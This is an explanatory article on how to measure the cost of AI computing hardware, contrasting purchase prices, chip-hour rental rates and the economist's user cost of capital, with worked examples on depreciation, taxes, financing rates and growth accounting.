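# Measuring the cost of AI compute: purchase prices, rental rates and the user cost of capital

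## What does it mean to say that AI computing has a cost?

AI computing, or compute, is the arithmetic that specialised processors do to build and run AI models. Compute and skilled staff are the largest expenses of the companies that develop such models, but careful estimates of what the same compute costs can differ widely. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard example. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, and that training the model cost about $40 million.

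The two estimates concern the same machines and are consistent. The $800 million is the cost of acquiring the machines. The $40 million is the value they lost during the training, plus the cost of electricity. After the training ended, their owner could still use them for other work.

The gap between the two measures matters more as the sums grow. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI, finds that by July 2026 the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, counting only the hardware's lost value and electricity. If the ratio for GPT-4 still held, a run that cost $400 million on that measure would use $8 billion of hardware, and a newspaper could report either number as "the cost" of the model.

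### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). These chips are fast because they have thousands of small computing cores that work in parallel, as Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

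AI chips need other equipment to work. Manufacturers mount several of them, often eight, in a server, which is a computer with its own ordinary processors and memory. Fast networking joins many servers into a cluster, which is housed in a data centre, a building that supplies power and cooling. Across the leading models that Cottier and colleagues studied, the chips made up 44% of the cost of hardware and electricity, the rest of the server 29%, the networking between servers 17% and the electricity 9%. An acquisition cost that left out the rest of the server and the networking would therefore omit about half of what a buyer pays for the hardware.

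A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, a cluster processes a very large amount of text or other data, measures how far off the model's predictions are, changes the numbers slightly and repeats this for weeks or months. Developers also run experiments and abandon some attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project therefore uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run. Their $40 million estimate for GPT-4 covers only the final run. They put the hardware cost of the whole project at $90 million.

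### Counting the work and counting the hours

One way to measure the size of a training run is to count its floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Matuschak (2023), in the study notes *GPT-4*, gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many. Epoch AI uses 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for its list of the largest models.

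FLOP measure the amount of computation in a job, regardless of which machine does it. Sellers of computing, however, charge for time, usually by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip available for one hour. Converting FLOP to chip-hours requires the speed of the chip. Nvidia's A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, on Matuschak's figures, so at top speed training GPT-4 would have taken about 19 million A100-hours. Chips in a real cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they averaged a third of their top speed, the total would be about 56 million A100-hours.

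Nvidia's next chip, the H100, performs 989 trillion operations a second, about three times as many, so it would need about a third of the hours. A price per chip-hour therefore means little unless the chip is specified.

Chip-hours also don't measure how long a run lasted. A thousand chips working for a thousand hours supply a million chip-hours, and so do ten thousand chips working for a hundred hours. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's training, which took two weeks in 2020, would take less than two hours on xAI's giant Colossus cluster.

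Multiplying the number of chip-hours used by the price per chip-hour gives an estimate of what a computation costs. For one OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, a duration of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give 86 million chip-hours and about $130 million, and the high figures give 396 million chip-hours and about $1.2 billion. These are extremes, since the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the chip-hours rather than the price.

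### The van and the delivery round

The bill above is the price of using machines, while the $800 million for GPT-4 is the price of buying them. Economists distinguish between the stock of machines and the flow of services they provide. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as a building full of chips. A flow is an amount per period, such as the computing those chips supply in a day.

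Suppose a firm needs a delivery van for the three busiest months of the year. It could buy a new one for $40,000 or hire one for $5,400. Another firm already owns a van, which is worth $40,000 when the busy season starts and $37,500 when it ends. That firm loses $2,500 in the van's value, plus the $500 it could have earned over the three months by selling the van and investing the money at 5% a year. Using its own van for the season therefore costs it $3,000, before fuel and a driver.

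The cost of the same deliveries can therefore be given as $40,000, $5,400 or $3,000. The $40,000 figure overstates what the rival spent on one season's parcels, because it still has a van worth $37,500. But a newcomer with no hire company nearby would have to buy a van, so $3,000 in the bank would not be enough for it to compete.

According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, so it too used its machines for about a quarter of a year. Lee also calculates that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size in the same time. Charging each of those runs the full price of the data centre would count the building and its chips about 70 times.

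### Three prices for one chip

**Acquisition cost** is the up-front price of the chips with their servers and networking. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) uses a list price of about $400,000 for an eight-chip H100 server, or $50,000 a chip. Cottier and colleagues recommend acquisition cost for judging barriers to entry and financial risk, because a company has to raise this sum before the work can begin and could lose a good part of it.

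**The rental rate** is the market price of one chip-hour, which is what computing costs a customer who has no chips. Even industry leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic have long rented much of their computing from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell time on them. The rate usually includes electricity and networking, as Cottier and colleagues point out in their summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), so adding a power bill would count the electricity twice.

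Rental rates vary, even for one type of chip. In June 2026, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* used a rate of $1.87 an hour for an H100 on the marketplace Vast.ai and found that rates on five other marketplaces were within 7% of that. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used the $55.04 an hour that Amazon's cloud business charged in July for a server with eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip.

**The user cost of capital** is the cost of owning the machines for a period, which is the value they lose plus the return the owner requires on the money invested in them. The rival firm's $3,000 is its user cost. Running costs such as electricity are extra. Most owners never charge themselves for using their own machines, so economists imagine that they do. Wilson's encyclopedia entry *User Cost* describes a firm that rents its equipment to itself at the price an outside customer would pay. The OECD's *Measuring Capital*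 (2009), a manual for government statisticians, likewise describes a price that the owner "charges to himself".

The required return is the part that estimates most often leave out. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* estimates that owning an H100 costs $1.89 an hour, almost exactly the rental rate, by spreading the purchase price (less the chip's expected resale value) over its years of use and adding electricity. That figure includes no return for the lenders or shareholders who put up the $50,000. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 also omits this return. According to the OECD manual, an owner who rented out equipment and charged only for its loss of value would make a permanent loss.

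Acquisition cost is reliably the largest measure only for short periods of use. Carpinelli and colleagues give figures for a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs: roughly $3 million to buy, $4.5 million once its share of land, building and cooling is included, and between $6.6 million and $10.1 million to rent for a year at the prices that large cloud companies quote. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year. Even if the rack and everything around it became worthless after twelve months, the owner's cost would be $4.7 million plus a return on the investment, well below the cheapest of those rents. Big customers negotiate discounts, but quoted rents like these are a poor guide to the owner's cost. By contrast, $50,000 would rent an H100 continuously for about three years at $1.87 an hour.

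### What the owner gives up

The $500 of lost interest in the van example is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up by making a choice. People forget it because it never appears on an invoice. A company that buys its chips with cash pays no interest, but it could have put the cash into something else of similar risk. At a return of 10% a year, $800 million would earn about $20 million in three months. That is half the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 and would be added to it, though the true addition would be smaller if the machines had already lost some of their value when the run began.

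Using a chip can also cost its owner the rent a customer would have paid. Cloud companies that develop their own AI must divide their chips between their own researchers and paying customers. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats a chip-hour as worth using in-house only if it is worth at least what a customer would pay. At the paper's rate of $2.40 per H100-hour, a company that uses 10,000 of its own H100s for a 90-day run gives up about $52 million in rent, whatever it paid for the chips.

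The owner of a chip gives up rent by using it only if someone else would have rented it. A company that suddenly offered a hundred thousand chips for rent would probably have to lower its price to find enough customers. The rental rate is therefore a good measure of what one more chip-hour is worth, but a less reliable one for an entire cluster.

### Two meanings of depreciation

The other part of the user cost is depreciation, a word with two easily confused meanings. Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value over a period. Some of it comes from wear. The rest is obsolescence, the loss of value when better or cheaper equipment appears, even if the old equipment works as well as ever. The OECD manual gives the example of a six-month-old car that drives like a new one but sells for 20% less. Economists measure this kind of depreciation from the prices of used assets, a method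 that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) traces to Hulten and Wykoff in 1981.

Accounting depreciation is a yearly charge in a company's books. The IASB's international standard, *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, defines it as the "systematic allocation" of an asset's cost, less its expected resale value, over its useful life. Under American rules, quoted in guidance from the accounting firm PwC, depreciation is "a process of allocation, not of valuation". In a textbook example from OpenStax, a firm that buys a delivery truck to use for five years spreads the cost over that period and does not base the yearly charge on the price of used trucks.

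A company that buys a $50,000 chip and expects to throw it away after five years records $10,000 of depreciation a year. If a much better chip comes out and the old one sells for only $30,000 after its first year, its economic depreciation that year was $20,000. If chips are so scarce that a year-old one still sells for $50,000, its economic depreciation was zero. Books kept at cost show $10,000 in both cases. American rules do not let a company raise the chip's book value to match the market, while the international standard lets it revalue a whole class of equipment. Under the international standard, book value cannot exceed the higher of the chip's resale value and its value in continued use, so a chip that still earns well can keep a book value above its resale price.

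Cottier and colleagues call their $40 million figure an amortised cost, which is an accounting term, but the figure is an estimate of economic depreciation. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve in computing speed per dollar, rather than taking a depreciation rate from company accounts. Economic depreciation is the relevant kind for an owner deciding whether to keep a chip for another year, because the owner needs to know what the chip would sell for now and in a year's time, and books kept at cost contain neither price.

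## How is the user cost of an AI chip calculated?

A first estimate of the user cost uses the chip's market price today, its market price in a year, and the yearly return that its financiers require. The formula that combines these numbers goes back to economist Dale Jorgenson's 1963 article, *Capital Theory and Investment Behavior*. *Tax policy and investment behavior* (Hall and Jorgenson, 1967) added taxes. Without taxes, the formula needs only basic algebra.

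### From a price to a year's rent

The price of a machine that lasts several years should equal the sum of its future rents, each discounted to its value today. A rent due later is worth less than the same sum now, because money can earn a return in the meantime. At a required return of 10%, $1,100 due in a year is worth $1,000 today, and so is $1,210 due in two years. If the price were lower than the sum of the discounted rents, investors would buy machines to rent out until they had bid it up.

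Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, starts from this equality and solves it for the rent. Write P₀ for today's price, r for the required return, and c₁, c₂, c₃ for the rents that come in at the end of each year:

P₀ = c₁/(1 + r) + c₂/(1 + r)² + c₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A year from now the owner will have collected c₁, and the machine's price, P₁, will be the discounted sum of what remains:

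P₁ = c₂/(1 + r) + c₃/(1 + r)² + …

Today's price is therefore the first rent plus next year's price, both discounted by one year: P₀ = (c₁ + P₁)/(1 + r). Rearranging gives

c₁ = rP₀ + (P₀ − P₁)

A year's rent has to cover the required return on the money tied up in the machine plus the value the machine loses that year. Later rents aren't counted separately because the resale price already includes them. If the machine's price is P, the required rate of return is r, and the machine loses a fraction d of its value in the year, the rent is c = P(r + d).

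*The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a teaching note, derives the user cost more quickly by comparing an investor who leaves money in the bank with one who buys a machine, rents it out for a year and resells it. Neither can earn more than the other for long, so the rent must cover the lost interest and the fall in resale value.

Jorgenson also shows that a firm that charges itself this rent for its own machines and maximises profit in each period will buy the same equipment as a firm that plans its whole future at once. The proof assumes that a firm can always buy as much equipment as it wants at the going price, which is a strong assumption for a company on a waiting list for chips.

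Next year's price is also a forecast, which "may or may not turn out to be correct" (Schreyer, Diewert and Harrison, 2005, *Cost of Capital Services and the National Accounts*). A company deciding whether to buy a chip, or setting a rent in advance, has to use the price it expects. Someone calculating last year's costs can use the actual price instead, and the two results may be very different.

### A $40,000 chip, year by year

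A hypothetical AI chip costs $40,000 installed, including its share of the server and networking. It loses 30% of its value each year, its financiers require a 10% annual return, and it does paid or useful work for 85% of the hours in a year. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

In the first year the required return is $4,000 and the loss of value is $12,000, so the user cost is $16,000. A chip used 85% of the time runs for 7,446 of the year's 8,760 hours, which makes the user cost $2.15 per used hour, before electricity, the building and staff. In each later year the same percentages apply to a smaller value.

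| Year | Value at start | Required return | Loss of value | User cost | Per used hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | $2.15 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $2,800 | $8,400 | $11,200 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $19,600 | $1,960 | $5,880 | $7,840 | $1.05 |
| 4 | $13,720 | $1,372 | $4,116 | $5,488 | $0.74 |

Discounted at 10%, the four rents are worth $33,440 today. The chip will be worth $9,604 at the end of the fourth year, which is equivalent to $6,560 today. Together, these equal the chip's $40,000 price.

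The chip does the same arithmetic in year three as in year one, but its user cost per hour is half as much. The four-year average is about $1.36 per hour, which understates the cost of training the largest models because developers tend to train them on their newest chips. A 90-day run on 10,000 of these chips in their first year has a user cost of about $39 million, compared with $400 million to buy the chips.

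The timing of payment makes a small difference. The formula assumes the rent is paid at the end of the year. Schreyer and colleagues prefer to value it at the beginning, when a rental company has to set its price. Dividing the $16,000 by 1.10 to do this gives $1.95 an hour. A customer who paid evenly through the year would owe about $2.05 an hour.

The inputs matter more. Each row of the next table changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

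| Change | Per used hour, year 1 | Per used hour, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.15 | $1.05 |
| Installed price $30,000 | $1.61 | $0.79 |
| Installed price $50,000 | $2.69 | $1.32 |
| Loss of value 20% a year | $1.61 | $1.03 |
| Loss of value 40% a year | $2.69 | $0.97 |
| Required return 6% | $1.93 | $0.95 |
| Required return 15% | $2.42 | $1.18 |
| Utilisation 60% | $3.04 | $1.49 |
| Utilisation 100% | $1.83 | $0.89 |

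Doubling the rate of value loss from 20% to 40% raises the first-year cost by two thirds but slightly lowers the third-year cost, because a chip that loses value quickly has little left to lose by then. A wrong assumption about value loss therefore distorts estimates most for new chips, which are the ones people argue about. A later section covers used-chip prices, which can be used to estimate the actual rate.

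The gap between forecast and outcome can be larger than anything in the table. If the year-old chip still sold for $40,000, its first-year cost would be the $4,000 return alone, or $0.54 an hour. If it sold for $20,000, the cost would be $3.22 an hour.

### Cheaper replacements and the double count

The 30% lumps together two causes, the chip's own ageing and the falling price of new chips that do the same work.

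An asset loses value as it ages, which is a cost to its owner, even if it works as well as it did when new. Schreyer and colleagues give the example of a light bulb, which shines as brightly as ever until it fails. An old bulb is still worth less than a new one because it has fewer hours left.

Jorgenson's formula separates the value a machine loses through ageing from the value it loses because new machines of the same quality get cheaper. The yearly user cost is approximately c = P(r + a + f), where P is the purchase price, r is the yearly cost of capital, a is the yearly rate of loss from ageing and f is the yearly rate at which the price of a new machine of the same quality falls. *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (Doms, Dunn and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a PC that costs $1,000 new and $550 a year later. New PCs still cost $1,000 by then but are 25% better, which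 the paper treats as a 25% price cut for the same quality. Of the 45% loss of value, 25 percentage points come from this price cut and the other 20 from ageing.

Adding the two rates is a convenient approximation. Strictly, they multiply, and the difference is noticeable for equipment that loses value this fast. In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004) acknowledge that for computers the additive formula "is not very good" as an approximation to yearly figures.

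Suppose new chips that perform as well as the $40,000 chip get 20% cheaper each year. After one year, an equivalent new chip costs $32,000, and the used chip sells for $28,000, or 87.5% of that price. Ageing has therefore reduced the chip's value by 12.5%, and cheaper replacements have reduced it by 20%. The two effects multiply, so the chip keeps 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70 of its original value, which matches the 30% loss in the example.

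Suppose an analyst finds that this chip's price fell 30% from last year to this year, then adds another 20% because "chip prices are falling by 20% a year". The 30% already includes that 20%. The analyst's user cost is (10% + 30% + 20%) × $40,000, or $24,000, which works out to $3.22 an hour instead of $2.15. This double counting overstates the cost by half, and it is an easy mistake to make because each number is correct on its own.

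It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count too little depreciation. Comparing a new chip with a year-old one on the same day's price list shows only the 12.5% lost to ageing. Using that figure as the whole of d in c = P(r + d) understates the user cost at $9,000, or $1.21 an hour. The correct treatment depends on how the prices were collected. A change in the price of the same chip between two dates already reflects both ageing and the fall in the price of new equivalents, so nothing should be added. Prices for chips of different ages on one date reflect only ageing, so the fall in the price of new equivalents still has to be included.

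Economists have used different names for the same quantity, as a list compiled by Doms and colleagues shows. The loss from ageing alone has been called "depreciation", "partial depreciation", "cross-section depreciation" and "economic depreciation". One author calls the combined loss "full depreciation", and others call it "time-series depreciation". Anyone who takes a rate of "economic depreciation" from the literature has to check whether it means ageing alone or, as in this reference, the whole fall in market value.

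The split between ageing and falling replacement cost is also less certain than the total loss in value. Doms and colleagues estimated that ageing reduced a PC's value by about 22% a year over its first five years when they used their own index of quality-adjusted PC prices, and by just over 34% when they used the official US price index, which fell more slowly. The used prices were the same in both calculations, so any fall in replacement cost that the index missed was counted as ageing. Geske and colleagues, using data from the same source, attributed most of the loss to falling replacement cost and most of the rest to obsolescence, such as the inability to run new software. They estimated that wear from age itself was negligible. Calculating a chip's user cost doesn't require this split if there is a reliable price for the same chip at two dates.

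Where no such prices exist, one option is to assume that the equipment's price rises in line with prices in general, which leaves only the required return and ageing in the formula. This is one of the two formulas that Schreyer and colleagues recommend to statisticians, but they warn that it can introduce a bias when equipment prices have a marked trend. The bias is large for chips, since dropping the 20% yearly price fall from the example cuts the user cost roughly in half.

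Inflation can cause a similar but smaller error. Schreyer and colleagues prefer inflation-adjusted returns because they are steadier, but the loss of value then needs the same adjustment. With 3% inflation, a 10% return becomes 6.8% and a 30% loss becomes 32%. Combining the 6.8% return with the unadjusted 30% loss understates the chip's cost by about 8%.

### What taxes change

A company that rents out a chip pays tax on its profit, so it keeps only part of each dollar of rent. Against that, tax law lets it deduct the price of the chip from its taxable profit, either at once or over several years. Hall and Jorgenson's formula, in the form that Doms and colleagues use, handles this by multiplying the user cost by a tax factor:

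tax factor = (1 − k − τz)/(1 − τ)

Here τ is the tax rate on company profits, k is any investment tax credit (a reduction in the tax bill worth some percentage of the purchase), and z is the present value of the tax deductions for each dollar spent. z is 1 if the company deducts the full price immediately, and lower if it has to spread the deductions over time, because later deductions are worth less.

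When z is 1 and there is no credit, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the tax factor is 1. At the US federal rate of 21%, deducting the $40,000 price saves the owner $8,400 in tax, so the chip costs $31,600 after tax. The owner keeps $12,640 of the $16,000 rent, which is 40% of $31,600, the same proportion as in the formula without taxes. The tax reduces the chip's cost and the rent by the same 21%, so the rent that the owner needs does not change.

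The United States now has a permanent 100% first-year deduction for eligible equipment that companies acquired after 19 January 2025, according to guidance from the IRS (2026), the US tax authority. AI servers generally qualify. The new law ended an earlier schedule that was phasing the deduction down, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Notice* (2026).

The new full-expensing rule saves the owner a modest amount. If the owner had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, z would be about 0.76 at a 10% return, the tax factor would be 1.064, and the chip's first-year cost would rise from $2.15 to $2.29 an hour. A company with no taxable profit benefits less from the rule because it has nothing to deduct the price from. If it had to wait three years to use the deduction, its cost would also be about $2.29. A tax credit lowers the cost more. The United States has at times offered a 10% credit,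 which on top of full expensing would reduce the first-year cost to $1.88.

Companies can also deduct interest, which Hall and Jorgenson account for by lowering the required return. Tideman (1976) objected in *Measuring the Cost of Capital Services*, a paper for the US Treasury, that this is correct only when equipment decays at a constant rate and the tax deductions match its actual loss of value. Full first-year deduction breaks the second condition. The simple tax factor is therefore an approximation for a chip financed mostly with debt, and Tideman proposes entering interest as a separate deduction alongside depreciation.

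### Which required return fits AI hardware?

The 10% required return in the example is a weighted average of the returns that lenders and shareholders require. Lenders accept a lower return because they are repaid before shareholders. Tideman weights each return by its share of the financing, so three quarters debt at 6% and one quarter equity at 20% give a required return of 9.5%. The interest rate on debt is often public, but the return shareholders require has to be guessed, as the 20% is here.

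Borrowing terms for AI hardware in 2026 ranged from about 5% to about 17%. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes the market in July. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells models and advice to lenders. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), from December, reviews the year's deals. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines one borrower, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips and buys them largely with loans.

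| Borrowing in 2026 | Yearly rate | Who or what stands behind it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, five-year bond | about 5.0% | all of Meta's business | Nishball and colleagues |
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion loan, March | 5.9% | a computing contract with Meta | Nishball and colleagues |
| CoreWeave, next loan, as planned in November | 7% to 7.5% | a computing contract, reportedly Meta's | Cape Fear Advisors |
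| SpaceX, lease of up to $51.3 billion | 8.28% | SpaceX's own credit | Cape Fear Advisors |
| CoreWeave, five-year unsecured bonds | about 10% | CoreWeave, after its secured lenders | Nishball and colleagues |
| Fermi, turbine and equipment loans | 12.3% to 16.9% | the equipment itself | Cape Fear Advisors |

Borrowing rates depend on the creditworthiness of whoever has promised to pay, and hardly at all on the equipment. CoreWeave borrowed at 5.9% when a Meta contract backed the loan and at about 10% on its own credit. Its own rate was already similar in May 2025, when it issued five-year notes at 9.25%. Nishball and colleagues interpret the gap of 0.9 percentage points between Meta's bond and the Meta-backed loan as what the market charges for the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver.

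Borrowing costs differ even among the strongest companies. Hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centres, have turned from cash to debt, and *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a clear gap between Meta and Alphabet on Meta's first euro bond. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* compares two specialist cloud companies, giving their rates over SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans in the United States. If SOFR was about 3.65%, as SemiAnalysis's figures imply, CoreWeave was paying about 9% and Nebius about 6%.

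The required return on a chip that Meta owns is higher than the 5% Meta pays to borrow. Meta's bondholders rely on its advertising revenue and would be repaid even if every chip it owned became worthless. Its shareholders would bear that loss, and they need a return for the risk. The 5.9% loan rate is also too low to use as the required return. Meta has promised to pay for the computing over a period of years whatever happens to chip prices, so Meta bears that risk and the interest rate doesn't include it.

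Nvidia has begun to sell protection against falling chip prices, which makes the price of that protection easier to see. Nishball and colleagues describe a programme in which Nvidia guarantees a cloud company a minimum price for its computing, typically for six years, and takes a share of any revenue above that minimum. In their model, a cloud company that rents its chips out for a year at a time earns 40.7% a year without the guarantee and 25.4% with it. Both figures are forecasts of returns in a sellers' market, and both are well above the minimum return investors would require. The gap between them still suggests that it is expensive to transfer the risk of falling chip prices.

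The interest rate on unsecured bonds, by contrast, is too high. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows from the loan agreements that CoreWeave's secured lenders have first claim on the cash from the customer contracts behind their loans. Holders of its ordinary bonds get what is left, and their 10% interest rate compensates them for that lower priority. A sensible required return for the whole chip should lie between the secured loan rate and the return shareholders want. If a loan at 5.9% covers 75% of the chip's cost and shareholders want 20% on the rest, the weighted average is 9.4%. Using the unsecured rate of 10% in place of 5.9% raises it to 12.5%.

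Customers finance some of the chips too. CoreWeave said in November that customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals that year and that loans could cover 70% to 100% of the spending on a deal. The company may pay no interest on a prepayment, but the customer gives up the return it could have earned on the money and will expect a lower price or earlier delivery in return. Prepayment therefore shifts part of the required return on the hardware to the customer without eliminating it.

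The user cost also helps to explain why lenders insist on long contracts. A typical loan for the $40,000 chip would cover 75% of the price, or $30,000, at 5.9% over five years, with equal yearly payments of about $7,100. If the chip earned exactly its user cost after running expenses, it would earn $16,000 in the first year, more than twice the payment. It would earn $7,840 in year three, or 1.1 times the payment, and $5,488 in year four, which is less than the payment. According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders look for cash of at least 1.3 times the payments. A chip whose rent falls by 30% a year cannot maintain that ratio for five years, so the lender wants a customer who has agreed to a fixed price for the full term.

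Lenders have started to make loans that run longer than the customer contracts behind them. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) examines a $2.6 billion loan from August that runs for about five years on contracts that average about three. On the assumptions above, the borrower would still owe about $13,000 after three years on a chip worth about $13,700, with no customer signed up for the rest of the loan term. CoreWeave had to add its own guarantee, and the loan covers only 70% of the cost of the chips.

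Borrowing became more expensive during the year. The Meta-backed loan of March cost 5.9%, while CoreWeave expected to pay at least 7% on the loan it was preparing in November. However, CoreWeave wanted to borrow more than 90% of the cost, which would make any loan more expensive. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* reports that the new loan runs for six years and that orders passed $8 billion, so lenders were still eager to lend at the higher rate.

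The required return should also not include risk that the forecast already covers. An analyst can account for the risk that a new chip will sharply reduce the value of the old one either by forecasting a pessimistic rate of value loss or by adding a premium for uncertainty to the required return. An analyst who raises the forecast loss from 30% to 40% to be safe, and then picks a 15% return because chips are risky, has probably counted some of that risk twice. Together, these choices raise the first-year cost in the example from $2.15 to $2.95 an hour.

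With a central forecast of value loss, returns between 8% and 13% seem defensible for AI chips at late-2026 interest rates. They give the $40,000 chip a first-year cost of $2.04 to $2.31 an hour. Differences within that range can determine whether an owner with thin margins makes money. In the SemiAnalysis model, raising the cost of funds from 5.62% to 10% cuts a cloud company's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. For estimating the cost of computing, however, the choice of return matters much less than whether the chip loses 20% or 40% of its value in a year.

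## How do productivity statistics measure the cost of computing equipment?

Government statisticians apply the user cost formula to whole economies, to work out how much of a country's growth comes from its buildings, machines and computers. The method, known as growth accounting, divides the growth of output between labour, capital and a remainder:

output growth = labour's share × labour growth + capital's share × capital growth + productivity growth

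The shares are the fractions of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1.5% and capital by 3%, and workers receive two thirds of income. Labour then accounts for one percentage point of growth and capital for another. Economists attribute the remaining point to multifactor productivity, which covers better technology and organisation. Because it is a remainder, it also includes any error in the other numbers. If capital had really grown by 6%, it would account for two points, and multifactor productivity would not have grown.

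### Equal in value, unequal in use

Productivity statistics weight each type of capital by what a year's use of it costs, rather than by what it is worth. Suppose a firm owns a building worth $1 million and servers worth $1 million, and requires a 10% return on both. The building loses 2% of its value a year and the servers lose 30%, so a year's use costs $120,000 for the building and $400,000 for the servers. The servers are half of the firm's capital by value, but they supply 77% of its capital services, the productive work that its capital goods do in a year.

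If the firm buys 20% more servers and keeps the same building, its capital grows by 10% when measured by value, but its capital services grow by about 15%. If capital's share of income is one third, an economist who used the first figure would attribute to productivity 1.8 percentage points of growth that came from buying servers.

The case for weighting assets by user cost is that a profit-maximising firm keeps buying servers until the extra output from the last one just covers its user cost. A dollar spent on servers must produce more each year than a dollar spent on a building, because it has to be recovered within a few years rather than decades. Erumban (2008), in *Capital Aggregation and Growth Accounting*, sets out the resulting calculation, which multiplies the growth of each asset by its share of total user cost and adds up the results. Like Jorgenson's proof, the argument assumes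 that firms can adjust their equipment freely. It also assumes competitive markets.

The correction is modest for a whole economy and larger in some industries. Erumban compared the two approaches in 26 industries in the United States and four European countries from 1979 to 2003. Measuring capital by value overstated yearly productivity growth by an average of 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points, depending on how he calculated the user cost. In finance, where computers were replacing longer-lived equipment, the overstatement was 0.18 to 0.66 points.

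Some official statistics count only depreciation as the cost of capital. The OECD manual argues against this because a lessor who charged only for depreciation would lose money. Leaving out the return on capital understates the cost of some assets more than others. In the example, depreciation is three quarters of the servers' user cost but only a sixth of the building's. Without the return, the firm's total cost of capital falls from $520,000 to $320,000.

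Governments don't sell most of what they produce, so statisticians value it at cost. Under the rules the OECD manual describes, the cost of a government's capital includes only depreciation, not a return on the money invested. A public laboratory's supercomputer therefore appears to cost less than an identical machine at a private company. The manual gives a practical reason for the rule, that there is no agreement on which interest rate to use, and a conceptual one, that statisticians are reluctant to have GDP rise whenever governments have to pay more to borrow.

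### Two ways to find the return

Statisticians can choose a required return from the financial markets, as a company deciding whether to buy a chip can, or they can calculate it from profits. Suppose the firm with the building and the servers earned $560,000 before depreciation. Subtracting the $320,000 of depreciation leaves $240,000, a 12% return on $2 million of assets. Economists call a return calculated this way the ex-post or endogenous return, and they call one chosen in advance the ex-ante or exogenous return.

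The backed-out return has the practical advantage that the costs of labour and capital add up exactly to income. Fixing the return at 10% would leave $40,000 unexplained, which might be monopoly profit, good luck or the earnings of an uncounted asset. The weakness of the backed-out return is that it counts this $40,000 as a return on the measured assets, whatever its source. If the firm also owned $400,000 of land that was missing from the data, its true return would be 10%.

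The backed-out returns can be odd. In *Rates of Return and Alternative Measures of Capital Input*, Oulton and Rincon-Aznar (2009) used data for 14 countries between 1971 and 2005 to calculate inflation-adjusted returns of 13.3% for the United States, 15.9% for Spain and 2.4% for Italy. Their estimate for Dutch mining was 61% a year. They consider the national figures too high because the data left out land and inventories, and they suspect that statistical offices assigned investment to the wrong industries.

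A difficulty with a fixed return is that someone has to choose it, but the choice has only a modest effect on the weights. This is because depreciation makes up most of the servers' user cost at all the returns considered here. The servers account for 77% of the firm's user cost at a 10% return, 75% at 12%, and 85% at 4%, the inflation-adjusted return that Erumban uses for the fixed-rate method.

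Oulton and Rincon-Aznar found similar results in real data. They compared the fixed and backed-out methods with a hybrid, which uses the expected return to weight one asset against another and actual profits to weight capital against labour. For whole economies, all three gave similar estimates of capital's contribution to growth. For individual industries, the fixed and backed-out estimates differed by more than half a percentage point a year in 56 of 154 cases. The hybrid estimates differed that much from the backed-out ones in only seven cases, all in finance.

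Whether the calculation includes changes in asset prices often matters more than whether it uses expected or actual returns. The OECD manual cites a Canadian study by Baldwin and Gu that calculated productivity in twelve ways, in which including or excluding price changes had a significantly larger effect on the results. If the servers' 30% loss of value splits between ageing and falling prices in the same proportion as the chip's did in the previous section, ignoring the price fall cuts the servers' weight from 77% to 65%.

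Researchers have sometimes left price changes out of the user cost because they can produce nonsensical results for buildings. When property prices rise quickly, the gain can exceed the return and depreciation combined, which makes the user cost negative. The user cost was negative in 746 of the 27,930 cases that Oulton and Rincon-Aznar calculated with the backed-out method, and more than half of those were for non-residential buildings. Falling prices raise the user cost of computers, so computers don't have this problem.

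### Measuring prices when quality changes

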